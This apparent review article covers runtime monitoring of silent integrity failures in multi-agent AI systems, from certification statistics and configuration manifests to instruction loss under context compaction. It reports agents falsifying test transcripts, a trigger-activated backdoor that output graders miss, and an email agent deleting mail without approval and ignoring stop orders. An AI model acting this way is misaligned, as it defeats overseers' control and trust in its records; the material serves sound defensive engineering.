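# Runtime monitoring of integrity failures in deployed multi-agent AI systems

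## What certification establishes and how a certified system can still fail

A multi-agent AI system is software in which several programs built on language models divide up a task and pass their results to one another. Organisations test such a system before they rely on it, but a system that passes every test can still fail later without anyone noticing. It may deliver a well-written result that looks complete but omits a decisive fact or relies on an outdated document, and no error message appears. Runtime monitoring checks the system while it runs, to catch such results before someone acts on them.

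### Agents, harnesses and certificates

An agent is a language model that plans steps and uses tools to carry out a task. A tool is any outside function the model can call, such as a database query or a search. EU law does not define "agent", so *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) describes agents by what they do: they break a goal into sub-tasks, call outside software, take intermediate steps without a person approving each one, change things outside themselves, and adjust the plan based on the results.

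The model only takes in and produces text. The software around it, the harness, controls what text reaches the model and carries out its tool calls. The harness has to select text because every model has a context window, a maximum amount of text it can take in at once, counted in tokens (words or pieces of words). When the material exceeds the window, the harness can cut the text at a fixed length (truncation) or replace earlier parts of the agent's history with a short summary (compaction). It can also avoid loading everything by searching a document store and placing only the best matches in the model's context (retrieval). In a system of several agents, one agent also passes data, findings or instructions to the next (a hand-off). Some text may be left out at any of these points.

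Certification here means any formal approval before deployment, whether the provider or an outside body assesses the system. The EU's conformity assessment is one legal form of it. What the approval proves depends on what the testers examined. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (Richard, Frase and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the model, the agent (the model with its memory, tools and control loop) and the deployed system, which consists of agents and the people who operate them. Some behaviour appears only in the deployed system, so good test results for each part do not establish how the whole will behave.

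### A loan file with ninety documents

A hypothetical lender reviews personal loan applications with four agents. The intake agent lists the documents in an applicant's file. The retrieval agent searches them for passages relevant to the lending rules, the analysis agent weighs those passages, and the report agent writes a recommendation for a loan officer. The lender certified the system on 300 test files, none with more than 40 documents, and found no failures. The system now handles 10,000 files a month, some with 90 documents. In one 90-document file, document 73 is a court notice of a bankruptcy, which disqualifies the applicant under the lender's rules.

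The report could omit the bankruptcy notice because of context limits. When the analysis agent's history approaches the size of the window, the harness compacts it, and the summary keeps the income and the debts but loses the bankruptcy. Data volume could have the same effect if the harness truncates the intake agent's list at a length that no test file reached. The retrieval agent would then receive a valid list that ends at document 60. Retrieval could also be at fault. If the search returns the 20 best matches, the notice might rank fifteenth in a file of 40 documents but twenty-seventh in a file of 90, where bank letters that mention credit more often outrank it. In all these cases, every tool call returns its success code, every hand-off has the right format, and the report agent writes a fluent recommendation from what it received.

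### Integrity failures

An integrity failure is a result that looks valid but rests on missing, altered, stale or inconsistent data or instructions, with no error signalled. It differs from a crash, which stops the work until someone restarts it, and from an ordinary wrong answer. If the analysis agent had the bankruptcy notice in its context and judged it unimportant, the lender could look for a better model or clearer rules. Neither would help if the notice never reached the agent, whose reasoning about the remaining documents may be faultless.

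The line between an integrity failure and an attack is less sharp, because an attacker can cause the same loss as an accident. *AI Agents Need Data Integrity* (Schneier and Ottenheimer, 2025) covers both. It defines integrity as a guarantee that nobody modifies data without authorisation and that every transformation of the data is verifiable, and it divides integrity into four areas: the input to a system, its processing, its storage and the context in which people use the information. Its examples of processing failures include the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, in which a control-room process did not refresh properly, without any attack. Its examples of storage failures include the SolarWinds case, in which Russian hackers inserted malicious code into a company's software packages and went undetected for 14 months. Integrity in this sense describes the condition of the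 data, so an attack is only one possible cause of an integrity failure. The lender's truncated list is a processing failure without an attacker.

Their list also includes conspicuous failures, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in 2024. Silent failures are harder to monitor. *Detecting Silent Failures in Multi-Agentic AI Trajectories* (2025) describes one that closely fits the loan file, "missing details in final output", in which the agent responds without an error but leaves out crucial information that the query asked for. Detectors that look for odd patterns in a run, such as an agent repeating the same steps, have little evidence to use here. According to *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026), an omission barely changes the structure of a run because it consists of ordinary text and tool use.

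### Gray failure

Engineers of large computer networks met a related problem before language-model agents existed. *Gray Failure* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, 2017) examined incidents in Microsoft's Azure cloud and found that subtle faults, which the failure detectors missed, were behind most of them. It defines a gray failure as one in which at least one application using a system observes that the system is unhealthy while the system's own observer reports that it is healthy. For example, a server may send heartbeats, which are regular signals that it is running. If the part of the server that answers requests gets stuck but the part that sends heartbeats keeps working, users get no response while the monitor still reports the server as healthy.

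This often happens because the check does not exercise the path that has broken. In one type of Azure incident, virtual machines had severe network problems, but the manager monitoring them received their heartbeats by a local route that bypassed the faulty network. It detected no problem until a user complained. The invented lender could make the same mistake if it checked that each agent responds, each call succeeds and the report has all its headings, because none of these checks follows document 73 from the file to the recommendation.

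The lender is in a worse position than the user in a gray failure, who at least notices the problem. A loan officer who reads a tidy recommendation has no reason to suspect that it leaves out a bankruptcy, so the system appears to be working to both the user and the monitor. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) uses the term "fail-plausible" for a related case, in which a model turns an internal error into fluent, false output. Gray failures also tend to get worse until the system goes down and the monitor registers the problem; Huang and colleagues give a memory leak as the typical example. An omitted document doesn't get worse in a way that would expose it, so the lender may learn of it when the borrower defaults, or never.

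Huang and colleagues propose to close the gap by having the system measure something closer to what its users experience. This is not enough to catch an omission, because the omission misleads users too, so the check has to compare the report with the file. Checking totals cannot replace that comparison. *Recursive Governance* (2026) gives the example of an agent that steadily approves 73% of credit applications while its reasons for approving them shift, which a test on the distribution of outputs would not detect. Checking whether the end result is successful also finds errors late. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026), a study of long agent runs, found that the first error tends to come early and then spreads through the later steps, none of which looks abnormal in isolation. It recommends checking individual steps wherever a check takes few resources.

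### What 300 clean runs prove

Suppose the lender's system fails independently on a share *p* of files. The chance that *n* files in a row come out clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of *p* at which this chance drops to 5%, so any higher failure rate would produce a clean test less than one time in twenty. Solving for *p* gives 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), a formula that *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies* derives for small medical trials in which no patient suffers the harm under study. With 300 files, the bound is 0.99%. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. Statisticians call this shortcut the rule of three, and here it gives 3/300, or 1%.

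At 10,000 files a month, 1% is about 100 failures. The test does not show that there are 100, only that it cannot rule them out at the usual level of confidence. The same formula also gives the chance that a flawed system would pass:

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 10,000 files | Chance that 300 test files all come out clean |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 10 | 74% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 22% |
| 1% | 100 | 5% |
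| 2% | 200 | 0.2% |

A larger test tightens the bound slowly. The lender would need 3,000 clean files to lower it to 0.1%, and 30,000 to lower it to one failure a month. The lender takes three months to handle 30,000 files.

Everything so far assumes that the testers would have recognised any failure they saw. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who summarise medical trials, advises checking how thorough the detection methods were whenever a report gives zero harmful events. The same check applies here, because a tester who grades only the final report, without a list of what the file contained, will pass a report that omits a bankruptcy. If the lender's testers would have caught only half of all omissions, the bound on the true rate doubles to about 2%, or 200 files a month. Better evidence is often available. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) reports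 that commercial tools already record the intermediate steps of agent runs, but that developers mostly look at these records while debugging and seldom turn their checks into automated tests.

The bound also holds only if the live files resemble the test files. More generally, according to Richard and colleagues, evidence supports a claim about the system in use only as far as the system version, conditions, sampled points and measures behind it match reality. The lender has no tests for files of more than 40 documents, so *n* is zero and the rule of three gives no bound. Suppose that 500 of the monthly 10,000 files are that large and that the system drops a relevant document in a fifth of them. The system would then fail 100 times a month, even if it were flawless on every kind of file in the test. One remedy is to test each condition separately. *ANI-Gamut* (2026), a benchmark of agent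 reliability, applies the rule of three in this way and plans on a few hundred runs for each condition in which the aim is to show a rate of damage below 1%. Another remedy is to monitor whether conditions stay within the tested range. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) treats a statistical certificate as valid within a stated range of conditions and has a monitor switch the system to a safe fallback outside it.

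An agent can stop matching the system that was certified even if its files stay the same. Richard and colleagues observe that an agent that keeps a memory between runs is not the same object from one week to the next, even when nobody has declared a change. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (2026) concludes that one-time certification is insufficient for agents. Research on how long a test result stays valid is scarce. In *Beyond Component Testing*, Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues (2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and found that 14 dealt mainly with validity over time, compared with 105 that dealt mainly with behaviour. These counts don't measure the quality of the papers' methods.

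### The number of possible paths

According to a familiar argument, the lender cannot avoid the limits of sampling by testing everything the system can do, because there are too many possible sequences of tool calls. An agent that may choose any of *k* tools at each of *n* steps can follow up to *k*^*n* different sequences. With 8 tools and 12 steps, that is about 69 billion, and at one test a second the lender would need more than 2,000 years. The number grows faster with the forty-function catalogue in tianpan.co's *Reachability Analysis for Agent Action Spaces* (2026), an engineer's blog post, where five steps allow more than 100 million sequences.

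In *On the Testability of BDI Agent Systems*, Winikoff and Cranefield (2014) counted the possible paths through an older type of agent, which chooses among plans that a programmer has written in advance. They found far more paths than in conventional programs of similar size. They were surprised that much of the increase came from failure handling, where the agent tries another plan after one fails. Language-model agents also retry, so there is little reason to expect them to have fewer paths.

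This is a sound argument against exhaustive testing but a much weaker one against testing in general, because *k*^*n* is a ceiling and a real system usually stays far below it. The design may make many sequences impossible. In the loan system, for example, the report agent cannot write before the analysis agent has finished. Other sequences differ in ways that do not matter, such as whether the applicant's income or address is looked up first. *AgentAssay* (2026) notes that the feasible paths generally cannot be counted exactly, but that a system with an explicit map of its permitted steps has a finite upper bound once the tester limits the length of a run. It also borrows a formula that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have missed. If testers see *d* distinct paths, of which *f*₁ appear exactly once and *f*₂ exactly twice, the total is roughly *d* + *f*₁²/(2*f*₂). If the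 lender's 300 runs had shown 40 paths, 12 of them once and 6 of them twice, the estimate would be 52, and the tests would have covered about three quarters of the paths.

Testers can also try to cover the parts of a path rather than whole paths. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) models a multi-agent system as a graph and checks whether the tests have reached every agent, every link from an agent to a tool and every delegation link between agents. A system with four agents and eight tools has at most 32 tool links and 12 delegation links, which a lender could cover in an afternoon. Winikoff and Cranefield give a reason to be cautious about such weaker standards. What an agent does at a given step can depend on everything that came before it, so a link that works early in a run may fail later.

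Some paths need no test because the operator can block them. *Efficient and Sound Probabilistic Verification for AI Agents* (2026) describes a monitor that holds back each tool call, works out the resulting state and refuses the call if that state breaks a rule. Richard and colleagues explain that established testing methods require testers to divide or bound the space of behaviour well enough for a sample to represent the whole, but not to list every behaviour. Agents make that condition harder to meet because they choose their own sources and carry memory from run to run. In the view of Richard and colleagues, broad claims about such a system lack support, but narrower claims about a bounded use remain possible where the methods are mature.

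Winikoff and Cranefield mention that covering every path through a program ignores the values of the data. A program that only squares a number, for example, has a single path, however many numbers there are. For integrity failures, the data values matter most. The loan system can take a file of 90 documents through the same agents, tools and hand-offs as a file of 40, so a lender that had tested every path would still not know whether document 73 arrives.

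## Recording the conditions under which the system was certified

The hypothetical lender needs a written record of its certified limits, meaning the versions, data volumes, context sizes and document sources that its certification tests covered. A file of 90 documents, for example, is a problem only because those tests stopped at 40. Without that record, operators cannot tell that the file is outside the tested range, and a monitor has no limit to check it against.

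Builders of self-driving cars and aircraft keep a similar record, which they call the operational design domain. According to *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), the European aviation regulator EASA defines it as the conditions under which a machine-learning component "is specifically designed to function as intended", including restrictions on place and time of day. Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues (2026) apply the idea to agents in banks in *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services*. Their working draft would give every deployed agent a profile that states how independently it works, in what setting, which actions it may take and which controls contain it. The claim that the agent is reliable holds only while the agent stays within all of these bounds.

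A record can set such bounds and still fail to cover the lender's problem. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* (Tuan and Sanyal, 2026) describes a certificate whose signature ties it to one version of the code, the model and the formal rule base, so any change to these voids it. Its bounds cover permissions, subject areas, safety rules, regulations and degree of autonomy, but not data volume, so the lender's system could go from 40 documents to 90 without exceeding them. The certificate is still a proposal, and the pilot study compared ways of writing test scenarios without testing the certificate's requirements. Tuan also founded the company that develops the platform.

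### What to record

A model's name is not enough to identify the system that was certified, because the same model can perform differently under different inference engines, the programs that load a trained model and generate text with it. In *The Silent Hyperparameter*, Pape, Evertz and Schönherr (2026) ran five open models under different engines while keeping the weights, sampling settings and hardware the same. One small reasoning model solved 78.5% of a set of school mathematics problems under the reference engine and 61.9% under Ollama. Much of the gap came from defaults that few users would think to check. Ollama added an extra start-of-text token to the prompt and penalised the model for repeating itself. After correcting such defaults, they still found smaller numerical differences in no consistent direction. The models had at most 30 billion parameters, so the size of the effect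 in the largest commercial models is still unknown.

The conditions an operator can record depend on who runs the model. Pape and colleagues recommend that an operator running a model on its own machines record the engine and its version, the exact model file and numerical precision, the hardware, the sampling settings and the template that formats the prompt. A customer of a hosted service can record only the provider, the exact model identifier, the date, the request settings and any fingerprint the provider returns. If a routing service picks the provider for each request, the record needs to include the provider chosen each time and any retries.

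The choice of provider matters even for an open model whose weights anyone can download. In *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?*, Li, He and colleagues (2026) measured hosted versions of such models in late 2025, using traffic from their own company's service. Providers of the same model differed in context length, speed and how they reported errors. A lender that switched to a cheaper provider with a shorter context window could therefore start losing text without changing its model.

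The harness needs its own entry. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (Gertler, Novelli and Floridi, 2026) cites a comparison on 169 programming tasks with limited context, in which one package of harness changes raised the number of complete solutions from 43 to 72 with the same model. The paper proposes a standard record with mandatory fields for the model in each role, the planning and stopping rules, the compaction policy, the tools and their input formats, permissions, retries and time limits. The effect of a time limit can change as the data grow. If the lender's search tool stops after two minutes and returns what it has found so far, the limit might never take effect on 40 documents but cut off every search on 90.

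The record should also include small conversion rules. Tuan and Sanyal report a trial at a Vietnamese bank in which an agent screening new customers missed two matches on a United Nations sanctions list because a rule for converting names had dropped the accents. For retrieval, the lender should record the index version, how the software splits documents into passages, and how many matches it returns.

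In a multi-agent system, the configuration also includes the connections between agents. Hsu and colleagues propose recording how the agents communicate, which of them may delegate work and how login credentials pass between them. They point out that three agents can together complete a transaction that none could complete alone. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) describes how a new tool, a credential with broader access or a changed hand-off rule can expand an agent's authority while the model and code stay the same. Current tools rarely capture all of this in one place. According to *Agentic Configuration Management (ACM)* (2026), they keep versions of selected items, such as prompts or workflows, but not of the complete configuration.

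The lender's record, with invented values, might look like this:

| Item | Certified value or range | Response to a difference |
|---|---|---|
| Model and serving | One dated model version from one provider, fixed request settings | Hold new files until someone reviews the change |
| Prompts and tool definitions | Exact text of each, identified by a hash | Hold new files until someone reviews the change |
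| Retrieval | Index version and settings, 20 best matches per search | Rerun the retrieval tests |
| Context and steps | No compaction in any test; at most 60 tool calls per file | Stop the run; a loan officer reads the file |
| File size | 1 to 40 documents, at most 120,000 tokens in total | A loan officer reads the file |
| Document sources | Applicant's uploads, one credit agency, the court register | A loan officer reads the file |
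| Agents and hand-offs | Four agents, in the order intake, retrieval, analysis, report | Stop the run |
| Pauses | No run resumed after more than an hour | Restart the file from the beginning |

The record should also give the number of test files in each range, because testers may have run few files near its upper end. Suppose only three of the lender's 300 files had between 36 and 40 documents. Even if all three ran without a failure, the formula used for the full test gives an upper bound of 63% on the failure rate for files of that size. The lender would do better to set its limit at 35 or test more large files.

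### Comparing the running system with the record

Listing every component of the deployed system in a manifest lets a program check that part of the record. The manifest gives each component's version and a hash, which is a short string computed from the component's content. Changing a single character of the content produces a different hash. At certification, a program hashes each prompt, tool definition and settings file and stores the results as the expected manifest. When a run starts, the program hashes what the harness has loaded and compares the two lists line by line. If the lender stores the second list with each run, an investigator can later see which configuration produced a given report.

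*Recursive Governance* recommends that the operator check the hash of the system prompt (the standing instructions that an agent receives) at every call. A mismatch raises an alert and suspends the agent until someone has reviewed the change. If this rule applied to every component, updating a minor software library would stop the lender's work. Hsu and colleagues instead distinguish changes that void the profile, changes that require a partial retest and changes that have no effect on the claim. Their first group includes new delegation paths and any change to the model or harness that can alter tested behaviour. A change may also have legal consequences if it amounts to a substantial modification under EU law.

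The comparison is reliable only if the second list is accurate. Gertler and colleagues warn that an agent able to switch off an approval step could also leave that change out of a record it writes. They cite an investigation of OpenAI's internal security tests of July 2026, in which agents had falsified small parts of about 7% of the transcripts examined, so that the recorded commands differed from those executed. The program that hashes the components should therefore run where the agents cannot access it and read the settings where they take effect.

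Customers of commercial models cannot hash the weights because they have no access to them. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) suggests that the provider issue a signed statement linking a model identifier to a particular version of its service. No working tool implements this specification, so in practice the lender's manifest holds a model name that the provider controls.

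### Why grading the outputs is not a substitute

*Stronger Judges Do Not See More* (Su, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether a good grader can detect any change that matters from an agent's answers alone, which would let a lender skip the manifest and have a grader read the reports. The study used an agent with six components and six altered versions of it, each with one component changed: the model, the system prompt, the tool definitions, the retrieval content, the software libraries or the step that edits the finished text. All seven versions answered 120 synthetic tasks in each of nine runs, producing 7,560 scored answers. Simple rules and two language models graded the answers, and a separate program compared the manifests.

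| Grader | Clean system accepted | Altered systems accepted (mean) |
|---|---|---|
| Standard rules | 97.6% | 88.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 99.9% | 89.3% |
| GPT-5-nano | 99.7% | 94.1% |
| Manifest comparison | 100% | 0% |

The study's title claims more than its numbers support. Both language models were also more lenient with the clean system, so the gap between the two columns is a fairer measure. It is 9 percentage points for the rules, 10.6 for Qwen3-8B and 5.6 for GPT-5-nano. The results show that a more capable grader can be worse at telling an altered system from a clean one, but two small models cannot establish a trend, and neither is close to the strongest models of late 2026. An altered system that still answers correctly deserves a good grade, and that grade does not show which components produced the answer. Asking GPT-5-nano to look for signs of tampering did not help. It flagged 54.0%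 of the clean outputs and 52.6% of those from the system with the altered prompt.

Su and colleagues also prove a limit that holds for graders of any strength. Let ε be the average difference between the output distributions of the altered and clean systems on the test inputs, on a scale from 0 to 1. For any test that looks at *N* outputs, the chance of flagging the altered system exceeds the chance of flagging the clean one by at most *N*ε. If a change to the lender's system has an ε of 0.0001, then grading 300 reports produces a gap of at most 3 percentage points between those chances. If ε is zero, no number of reports helps. Su and colleagues produced such a case with a hidden instruction that took effect only when a trigger word appeared. One model made the same decisions as the clean system on the ordinary tasks, but gave harmful answers 81% of the time on inputs with the trigger.

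The manifest comparison's perfect score in the main test overstates its reliability, because the test altered only components that the manifest listed. A further test raised the sampling temperature, which controls randomness and was not in the manifest. A third of the outputs changed, but every hash still matched. Conversely, rewording the prompt without changing its meaning produced a mismatch, although every decision stayed the same. A matching manifest therefore rules out changes only in the components it lists, and a mismatch should be reviewed before anyone concludes that the system has become worse.

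### When the provider changes the service

A provider's own servers are the largest component that most customers cannot list. In September 2025, Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* described how faults in its serving infrastructure had degraded answers from its Claude models for several weeks while the model names stayed the same. From 5 August, a routing error sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers set up for a longer context window. A routine load-balancing change on 29 August increased the misrouting, which affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests in the worst hour, on 31 August. Two further faults arose in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other, a compiler bug, could discard the most probable next token.

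Faults in a small share of requests can affect a large share of longer tasks. If the lender's agents made 50 independent requests for each loan file, a fault in 0.8% of requests would affect about a third of the files. In reality the requests were not independent. A user once sent to the wrong server was likely to be sent there again, which concentrated the faults among fewer users. Even so, about 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server. The misrouted share also depended on how users reached the model, and on Amazon's cloud service it peaked at 0.18% of Sonnet 4 requests.

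Anthropic admitted that its evaluations had not captured the problem, partly because Claude often recovers well from isolated mistakes. It has since committed to running quality evaluations continuously on its production systems. A customer can do something similar by sending a fixed set of files with known answers through the live system every day. The set would need to be large, since a fault that affects 1% of files would affect none of 100 daily test files more than a third of the time.

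A customer's record could have helped more in a later incident, which originated in the harness. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, from April 2026, traced complaints to three changes in its agent products and found the underlying model service unaffected. The company had lowered the default reasoning effort, added a prompt line limiting the length of answers, and introduced a bug that kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning in sessions that had been idle for more than an hour. Hashes of the prompt and settings would have revealed the first two changes on the day they took effect, but not the harm they did. The bug had passed code reviews and automated tests, and it appeared only after a long pause, which is why the lender's table has a row for pauses.

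### Readiness contracts

Dependencies can also fail while every component stays the same, for example when a password expires, an outside database renames a field, or a nightly index update stops running. Levy and Berger (2026), in *Toward Continuous Assurance for the Democratization of AI Agent Creation in Industry*, propose checking for this with a readiness contract, which lists the minimum observable conditions for an agent to count as fit for use. A program tests these conditions on a schedule and after every relevant change. Their example contract, for an agent that extracts information from technical documents, requires that the agent's sources and index are reachable, typical searches return current and relevant material, its tools run and return the expected fields, its output has the required structure, and a named person is responsible for it.

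The lender's contract might require a search of the court register each morning for a bankruptcy it is known to contain. An empty result would show that the connection had failed, which could otherwise make a real applicant's record look clean. The contract would also require checks that the credit agency's replies still contain every expected field, that the agents' permissions remain valid and that the index update ran overnight.

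The evidence for readiness contracts is thin. Levy and Berger built an auditor from a customised chatbot and gave it six scenarios, such as a missing source document or an agent without an owner. Its verdict matched the expected one in all six, and it reported readiness as unknown where the evidence was insufficient. However, Levy and Berger wrote both the scenarios and the expected findings, and in at least one case the transcript already contained the tool's error message. The exercise shows that an operator can turn such a contract into usable findings, but it does not estimate how many real failures the checks would catch or how many false alarms they would raise.

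### Changes in the incoming data

Manifests cannot detect changes in incoming data. *KYA* (2026), which proposes hashing agent definitions to detect unapproved changes, acknowledges that its method does not detect when a tool returns different data or when the content of a document collection changes. In the lender's case, every hash can match and every condition of the readiness contract can hold while the intake agent's list ends at document 60.

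This is the reason to record input limits beside the component versions. Before the intake agent starts, an ordinary program counts the documents and tokens in the applicant's file and compares them with the certified range. It has to count the stored documents because the intake agent's list may be incomplete. If a file has 90 documents and exceeds the limit, it goes to a loan officer, who reads it in full. If 500 of the 10,000 monthly files exceed the limit, loan officers must read about 25 each working day, which gives the lender a practical reason to extend its tests to larger files.

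Separate limits on documents and tokens can miss untested combinations of the two. A file with 38 documents and 115,000 tokens is within both of the lender's ranges, even if every test file with that many documents consisted of short letters. More generally, *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* notes that engineers often turn to machine learning because they cannot fully specify the operating conditions. A file within every recorded range may therefore still differ from the test files in a way that nobody thought to record, such as a court notice that now arrives as a scanned image.

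## Checking that instructions survive context limits

The lender's record lists compaction as an untested condition because no test file filled an agent's context window. A file of 90 documents can fill it, and the harness then removes some of the text, which may include the lending rules. The analysis agent could then read the court notice in document 73 and pass over it, because the rule that makes a bankruptcy disqualifying would no longer be in its context.

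### How a harness shortens the history

At every step, the harness sends the model the history of the run so far, including the instructions, messages, tool calls and results. The history is compacted when it reaches a threshold, usually 90–95% of the context window according to *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly* (Salle, Bhatnagar et al., 2026). Some systems compact earlier. AWS's *Compaction*, a guide to the feature for Claude models, gives a default of 150,000 tokens, although Claude Opus 4.6 accepts a million. *Context Compaction Theory* (2026) links early compaction to "context rot", models' tendency to perform worse as their input grows.

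When the context reaches the threshold, the harness can delete text by a fixed rule, such as keeping only the latest messages or replacing old tool results with a placeholder. More often it has a model, usually the one doing the task, summarise the work so far. It then opens a new context with the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue. The agent can read the removed text only if the harness has saved a copy. Harnesses differ in how much information they give the agent about the change. According to *Wait...what was I doing?* (2026), the Pi harness begins each new context with a sentence explaining that a summary has replaced the earlier conversation.

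The same paper describes a summary as a prediction of what the rest of the session will need. After 57 documents without a bankruptcy, a bankruptcy rule may look unnecessary. The summary also has little room for it. *Lost in Context Compaction* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that summaries of 100,000-token histories were on average 182 times shorter than the histories themselves. Summaries of longer histories were barely longer. One model wrote 672 tokens about a history of 10,000 tokens and 857 about a history of 100,000. Each instruction therefore has to share about the same space with ten times as much material. In sessions with many tool calls, up to about 90% of the users' standing instructions survived at 10,000 tokens. At 100,000, one of the better summarisers kept 36%.

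### An inbox larger than the test inbox

In February 2026, Summer Yue, who directs alignment work at Meta, let OpenClaw, an open-source assistant that runs on the user's own computer, access her email. She told the agent to suggest what to archive or delete and to wait for her approval. Goldman (2026) reported in *Fortune* that the workflow had run well for weeks in a test inbox. Her real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, and Yue wrote in a post that Willison (2026) reproduced that the agent "lost my original instruction". It started deleting mail, ignored three orders to stop in three minutes, and kept going until she ran to the computer and ended the process.

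All the accounts depend on Yue's own posts and screenshots, and the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) says the event "reportedly" happened. The cause is also not fully settled. Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* quotes Yue as saying she had earlier deleted instructions telling the agent to be proactive and might have missed one.

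Wang and colleagues rebuilt the situation with an inbox of 460 emails and gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. They ran the agent up to the point of compaction 20 times, then resumed each run five times, with a different wording of "continue" each time, for a total of 100 sessions. The agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards, it deleted mail without approval in 30 sessions. The summary had kept the user's instruction in 25 of the 100 sessions. The agent deleted mail in two of those 25 (8%), compared with 28 of the 75 without the instruction (37%). Because the 100 sessions came from only 20 summaries, these percentages are less precise than they would be with 100 independent sessions.

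Restating the instruction in the first message after compaction reduced the number of sessions with the problem from 30 to 13. In one of the 13, the agent wrote a statement resembling an approval and then acted on it. An operator therefore has to check both that the instruction is still in the context and that the agent follows it.

Yue's test inbox had the same weakness as the lender's 300 files. It was too small to trigger the mechanism that failed.

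### The Governance Decay experiments

*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) measured this loss in June 2026 across nine tasks. Each session began with a policy in an ordinary message, continued with harmless work and ended with a request that the policy forbade. In one task, the policy banned email to outside addresses and the user later asked the agent to email one. A program detected violations by checking the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect, so the count did not depend on another model's judgement. Seven models attempted each task three times under each of seven conditions, for a total of 1,323 episodes.

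No model broke a policy that was still visible in the full history. After one compaction, the violation rate rose to 30%, and with no policy at all it was 47%. Rates varied widely by model, from 0% for GLM-5.1 and 4% for Gemini-3.5-flash to 59% for both DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Each model's rate comes from 27 episodes, so by the formula used for the lender's 300 files, GLM-5.1's 0% is compatible with a true rate of up to about 10%.

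Chen then had a language model check whether each summary still contained the policy. The violation rate was zero in the 90 episodes where the summary kept the policy and 38% in the 315 where it was missing. Outsiders who can place text in an agent's context can also cause this loss deliberately, and the 38% includes episodes that simulated this.

Compaction raised violations by 50 percentage points for local policies, such as a spending limit or a requirement to write emails in English, but by only 6 points for general safety norms. Violations did not increase for two of these norms, which prohibit disclosing a customer's social security number and switching off audit logs. Models learn in training to refuse such requests, so they refuse without being instructed to. The lender's bankruptcy rule is a local policy, and a model without it has no particular reason to reject the applicant. A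 system that has lost every lending rule could therefore still pass a general safety test.

To find out which component was responsible, Chen had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table gives the violation rates on the five tasks with local policies. Each cell covers 15 episodes.

| Model that wrote the summary | DeepSeek as agent | GLM as agent | Claude as agent |
|---|---|---|---|
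| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good result in the main test came from its summaries. When it acted on a summary by DeepSeek, it broke the policy in more than half of the episodes. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. That goes slightly too far, because the violation rate with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on the agent, although the summariser had the larger effect. In a further test with GLM, a summary without the policy led to violations in 60% of episodes, and putting the policy back into the same summary reduced them to zero.

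### How far the results carry over

Chen deliberately made the compaction aggressive by tightly limiting the summary's length. With a limit of 300 words, the policy survived 88% of the time and the violation rate was 7%. With a limit of 15 words, the policy survived 23% of the time and the violation rate was 28%. The position of the policy mattered even more. A policy in the system message, which the harness preserved, did not decay, so the study is not evidence that harnesses lose their system prompts. After compaction, the violation rate rose by 50 percentage points when the same policy was a user's instruction, 45 when it was a memory entry and 33 when it came from a tool.

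The failure occurs in software that developers use. Chen tested the summarising component of LangMem, a memory library for agents, and measured violation rates of 95% for DeepSeek and 70% for GLM. A component of Microsoft's AutoGen that keeps only recent messages removed the policy every time, and DeepSeek then broke it in all 20 episodes. These tests used few episodes and mostly the model that had done worst.

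Salle and colleagues tested stronger models on programming tasks that take hours. In one benchmark, the first message contained three rules against cheating, and the summary prompt explicitly asked for constraints that should persist. Summaries by Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.51 of the three rules, compared with 1.76 for GPT-5.4 and 2.73 for GPT-5.3-Codex. The loss grows because each summary builds on the previous one. About one rule was missing from the first summary and about two from the tenth.

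Task scores barely showed this. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 performed about the same whether the harness compacted their context often or rarely, because the agents could reread their own files to see what they had built. They could not recover the rules this way because no file contained them.

Estimates of how many instructions survive compaction differ widely. Wang and colleagues found that compaction kept only 17% of the instructions they had inserted into long conversations. In 44 real programming sessions, Salle and colleagues found that 81% of 269 user instructions survived the next compaction. The test conditions could explain much of the gap. Wang and colleagues relied mainly on smaller models and included two simple methods that kept almost nothing. Their inserted instructions were also unrelated to the surrounding conversation, whereas the real users gave instructions about the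 work in progress. Even in the real sessions, the summaries dropped 37% of the instructions about what to leave alone and 36% of those about how to work, but only 6% of the descriptions of what to build. Neither overall rate can replace a measurement on the lender's own files and rules.

### Protecting the rules from compaction

Chen's remedy, constraint pinning, changes only the harness. The harness keeps the rules in a separate store that compaction does not touch, inserts them word for word after every compaction, and checks that the new context still contains them. The pinned policy took up about 47 tokens. With pinning, no model broke a policy in the 189 episodes of the main test, which puts the upper bound on the failure rate at 1.6% for tasks of this kind. The agents also completed 99% of permitted requests with pinning, compared with 90% when the policy was in an uncompacted history,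 so pinning did not make them overcautious.

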